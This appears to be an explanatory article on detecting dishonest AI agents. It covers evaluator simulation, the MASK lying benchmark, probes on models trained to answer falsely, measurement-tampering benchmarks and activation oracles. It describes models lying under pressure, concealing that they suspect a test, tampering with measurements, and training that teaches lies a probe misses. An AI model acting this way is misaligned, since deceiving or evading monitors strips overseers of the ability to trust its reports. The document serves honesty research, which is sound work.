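If the answer changes between the two conversations, the agent is probably simulating its evaluator, because its evidence about the wind is the same in both. Two false answers could come from ignorance or from simulation. To find out which, testers can ask the agent for a decision that depends on the wind, such as whether to operate a crane that day. An agent that advises stopping the crane but reports "no wind" is acting on a belief it does not report.

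Two true answers are also ambiguous, since an agent may behave well because it suspects a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes cases from Anthropic's pre-release checks in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

### What 300 clean answers show

If an agent makes no false reports in 300 independent tests of this kind, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of false reports, p, is below about 1%. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, the same formula used for random checks on an evaluator.

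| Independent tests | False reports | Upper limit on the rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

An agent that answers a million questions a day could stay within a 1% limit and still give nearly 10,000 false reports. The tests must also be independent. If the testers wrote their 300 questions by rewording ten situations, the agent may treat all versions of a situation alike, and the true limit could be closer to 26%.

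The limit applies only to situations like those the testers sampled. If 5% of the questions in real use are of a different kind, and the agent answers all of those falsely, its overall rate of false answers could be about 6% even though it passed every test.

### What an agent's behaviour leaves open

More tests of the same kind lower the statistical limit, but they do not show what the agent would do under different conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent acts on an internal model of the world. In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The observer has unlimited data on both treatments, and the AI's beliefs about their effects on these patients are exactly right. Doctors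 then want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level.

Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree perfectly on all the existing data but lead to opposite choices for the new patients:

| | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other | 80% | 40% |

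In the existing data, 40% of patients happen to have the blood pressure that the drug produces, and the models agree about them. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that pressure, so the AI could believe almost anything about them. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the advantage the AI expects from B could lie between −0.4 and +0.8. Since this range includes zero, an observer cannot rule out either choice.

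The range is 1.2 wide, which is twice the share of patients whom nobody has observed in the new condition. If 95% of the existing patients had already had that blood pressure, the range would be only 0.1 wide. This gives testers a reason to put an agent into the conditions they worry about instead of asking more questions under familiar ones. Bellot and colleagues also prove that data from several environments can narrow the range.

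Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total, the range runs from −0.55 to +0.88. If the AI has its own idea of health, and this agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient, the range is no wider than −0.64 to +0.82. With no known connection between the AI's idea of health and the doctors' measure, the value could be anything from −1 to +1. An evaluation simulator is a difficult case for this kind of inference because its goal agrees with the intended one until the evaluator makes a mistake.

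### Why an accuracy score is not an honesty score

Many tests of truthfulness only count true answers. Imagine two agents that answer the same 100 questions:

| | Beliefs that are true | Answers that match its beliefs | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable agent that lies on 20 questions it knows | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Less knowledgeable agent that never lies | 70 | 100 | 70 |

The agents get the same accuracy score. Training the first agent on more facts would raise its score even if it lied just as often.

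The MASK benchmark avoids this by asking the model separately what it believes. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For yes-or-no claims, Ren and colleagues add two indirect questions to check that the model's belief is consistent.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure to lie, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and to stand by a falsehood the model has already told. For one kind, testers don't need to ask separately what the model believes, because the prompt supplies the facts.

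Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in March 2025. They list lying rates for ten leading models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are a baseline and do not describe current models.

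The headline score counts only outright lies, so a model that always evaded the question would get a perfect score. No model that Ren and colleagues show was honest in more than 46% of cases by the stricter measure of stating its belief under pressure. A language model sorted the replies, and its final verdicts agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a 150-example sample. The headline score also doesn't separate lies told directly to a user from text, such as a press statement, that the user could use to deceive others. An agent might write a false press statement on request and still answer its user's questions honestly.

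An evaluation simulator could still pass MASK, so testers would have to add questions that the evaluator gets wrong, or look for the belief inside the network.

### Linear probes and models with a planted quirk

The simplest way to look inside a network is a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls "the dumbest possible technique". Suppose a network has only three neurons, with average activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) on true statements and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) on false ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction from false to true, (0.6, 0, −0.2). A new statement with activations (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40 along this direction. The probe classifies it as true because the midpoint between the two averages scores only 0.26.

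*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tests whether probes still work when a model gives false answers. The researchers trained eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, a model prompted with "Bob" should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should call 31 + 24 = 65 true and 31 + 24 = 55 false.

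The hardest test took probes trained only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. Each probe was scored by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. Probes trained to predict Bob's own answers scored 53%, and probes trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 87%. The best method for transferring a probe from Alice to Bob scored 79%, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

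A probe is ambiguous in the same way as an agent, because the truth and the model's answer are the same on Alice's questions and the probe could learn to detect either. Mallen and colleagues found that probes on the middle layers of the network usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. They therefore recommend using the earliest layer on which a probe does nearly as well as the best one. Developers can apply that rule without knowing the true answers to any of Bob's questions, but they would need some of those answers to check that it had worked.

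These models had learnt to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, so they certainly had the correct answers. A real agent might not have them, and its prompts would not contain a name that shows when it will answer wrongly.

### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the guarded diamond into a test for language models. The vault is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber both act. Three measurements then check the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes a diamond. In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock after the protector has changed the code that reports the shine and the description. All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

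The developers know the truth only for simple programs without tampering. They have to build a detector that separates real successes from fake ones using only these programs and the measurements. One of the best methods trains a probe to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree, since these often result from failed tampering. The developers hope the probe will also react when the tampering succeeds.

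Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. In a dataset of stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive its auditor, the method based on disagreements did best but was far from perfect. Some baselines tended to rate the fake successes above the real ones. In the most realistic dataset, where the task was to judge whether a program that passed its tests was correct, no method made much progress. The models could barely predict the test results there, and a wrong program that passes its tests leaves no trace of failed tampering.

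### Turning activations into words

A probe tests for one thing that its makers chose in advance. More recent methods let testers ask questions about a network's activations in ordinary language. Researchers have tried several of these methods on models trained to keep a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, but the researchers could recover it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

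In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. The copy, called an activation oracle, learnt from about a million examples in which it had to describe hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words before or after a passage. Testers insert activations from the suspect model into the oracle's prompt and ask, for example, what the secret word is.

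On 20 models that each kept a secret word, the oracle answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. On two of the three kinds of secret, it matched or beat the best methods that need no access to the internals. On the third, testers did better with simple tricks such as having the model continue a message that began "The secret is".

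These scores are too low to rely on a single reading. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people. The models could answer over 80% of open questions about these people, but for the open-weight models the oracles recovered only about 14% of the facts from activations. The oracles also often guess wrong, and they were not trained to express uncertainty.

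Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method needs no labelled answers. One model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and both are rewarded when the copy is accurate. The reward encourages informative descriptions but does not require them to be true, so the researchers confirmed their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with independent methods. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), by contrast, the model learns a second persona that can report on the first from inside the same network.

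*Split Personality Training* is based on the idea, taken from earlier work, that a model can explain its own computations better than a different model can.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that even single neurons can help auditors find hidden behaviours, though they usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous facts seemed to hide the facts instead of removing them, so testers who only asked the model questions could have mistaken this for ignorance.

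Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the need for these tools has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

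Even a fairly good detector would raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's answers are lies, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag nine lies and about 50 honest answers, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. Developers could still use it to choose which answers to investigate.

### When the test becomes the reward

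Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, and they suggest research on feedback from interpretability tools. Developers might therefore try to avoid the theorem's result by rewarding an agent when a probe indicates that it believes what it says. But the probe would then be part of the evaluator, and the agent could learn to exploit the probe's mistakes too.

Take a question on which the ordinary evaluator is wrong, so that a false answer earns 1 and a true one earns 0. The developers subtract 2 whenever the probe detects a lie. At the start of training, the agent's answers might look like this:

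| Answer | Share of answers | Reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 0 | +0.4 |
| Lie that the probe detects | 45% | −1 | −0.6 |
| Lie that the probe misses | 5% | +1 | +1.4 |

Training makes detected lies rarer, and at first it may replace most of them with true answers. Suppose that 95% of the agent's answers are eventually true and 5% are lies that the probe misses. The mean reward is then 0.05, so the advantage is −0.05 for true answers and +0.95 for undetected lies. From then on, training replaces true answers with lies, and the probe detects none of them.

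This can happen even if the agent does not know about the probe. The same network produces both the answers and the activations, so training can change how it represents a lie as easily as it can stop the lying. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the probe played no part in the reward, but ordinary training had already shifted its scores so much that most bluffs passed its original cutoff.

Developers who reward an agent this way therefore need a separate test that has no influence on training. Updating the probe with new examples of lies would help, but only with the kinds of lie the developers can already recognise.

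Using a test to choose between finished agents can also spoil it. Suppose a dishonest agent has a 5% chance of passing, and the developers train 20 such agents, changing the method after each failure. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To judge the agent that passed, the developers would need test questions they had not used in choosing it.
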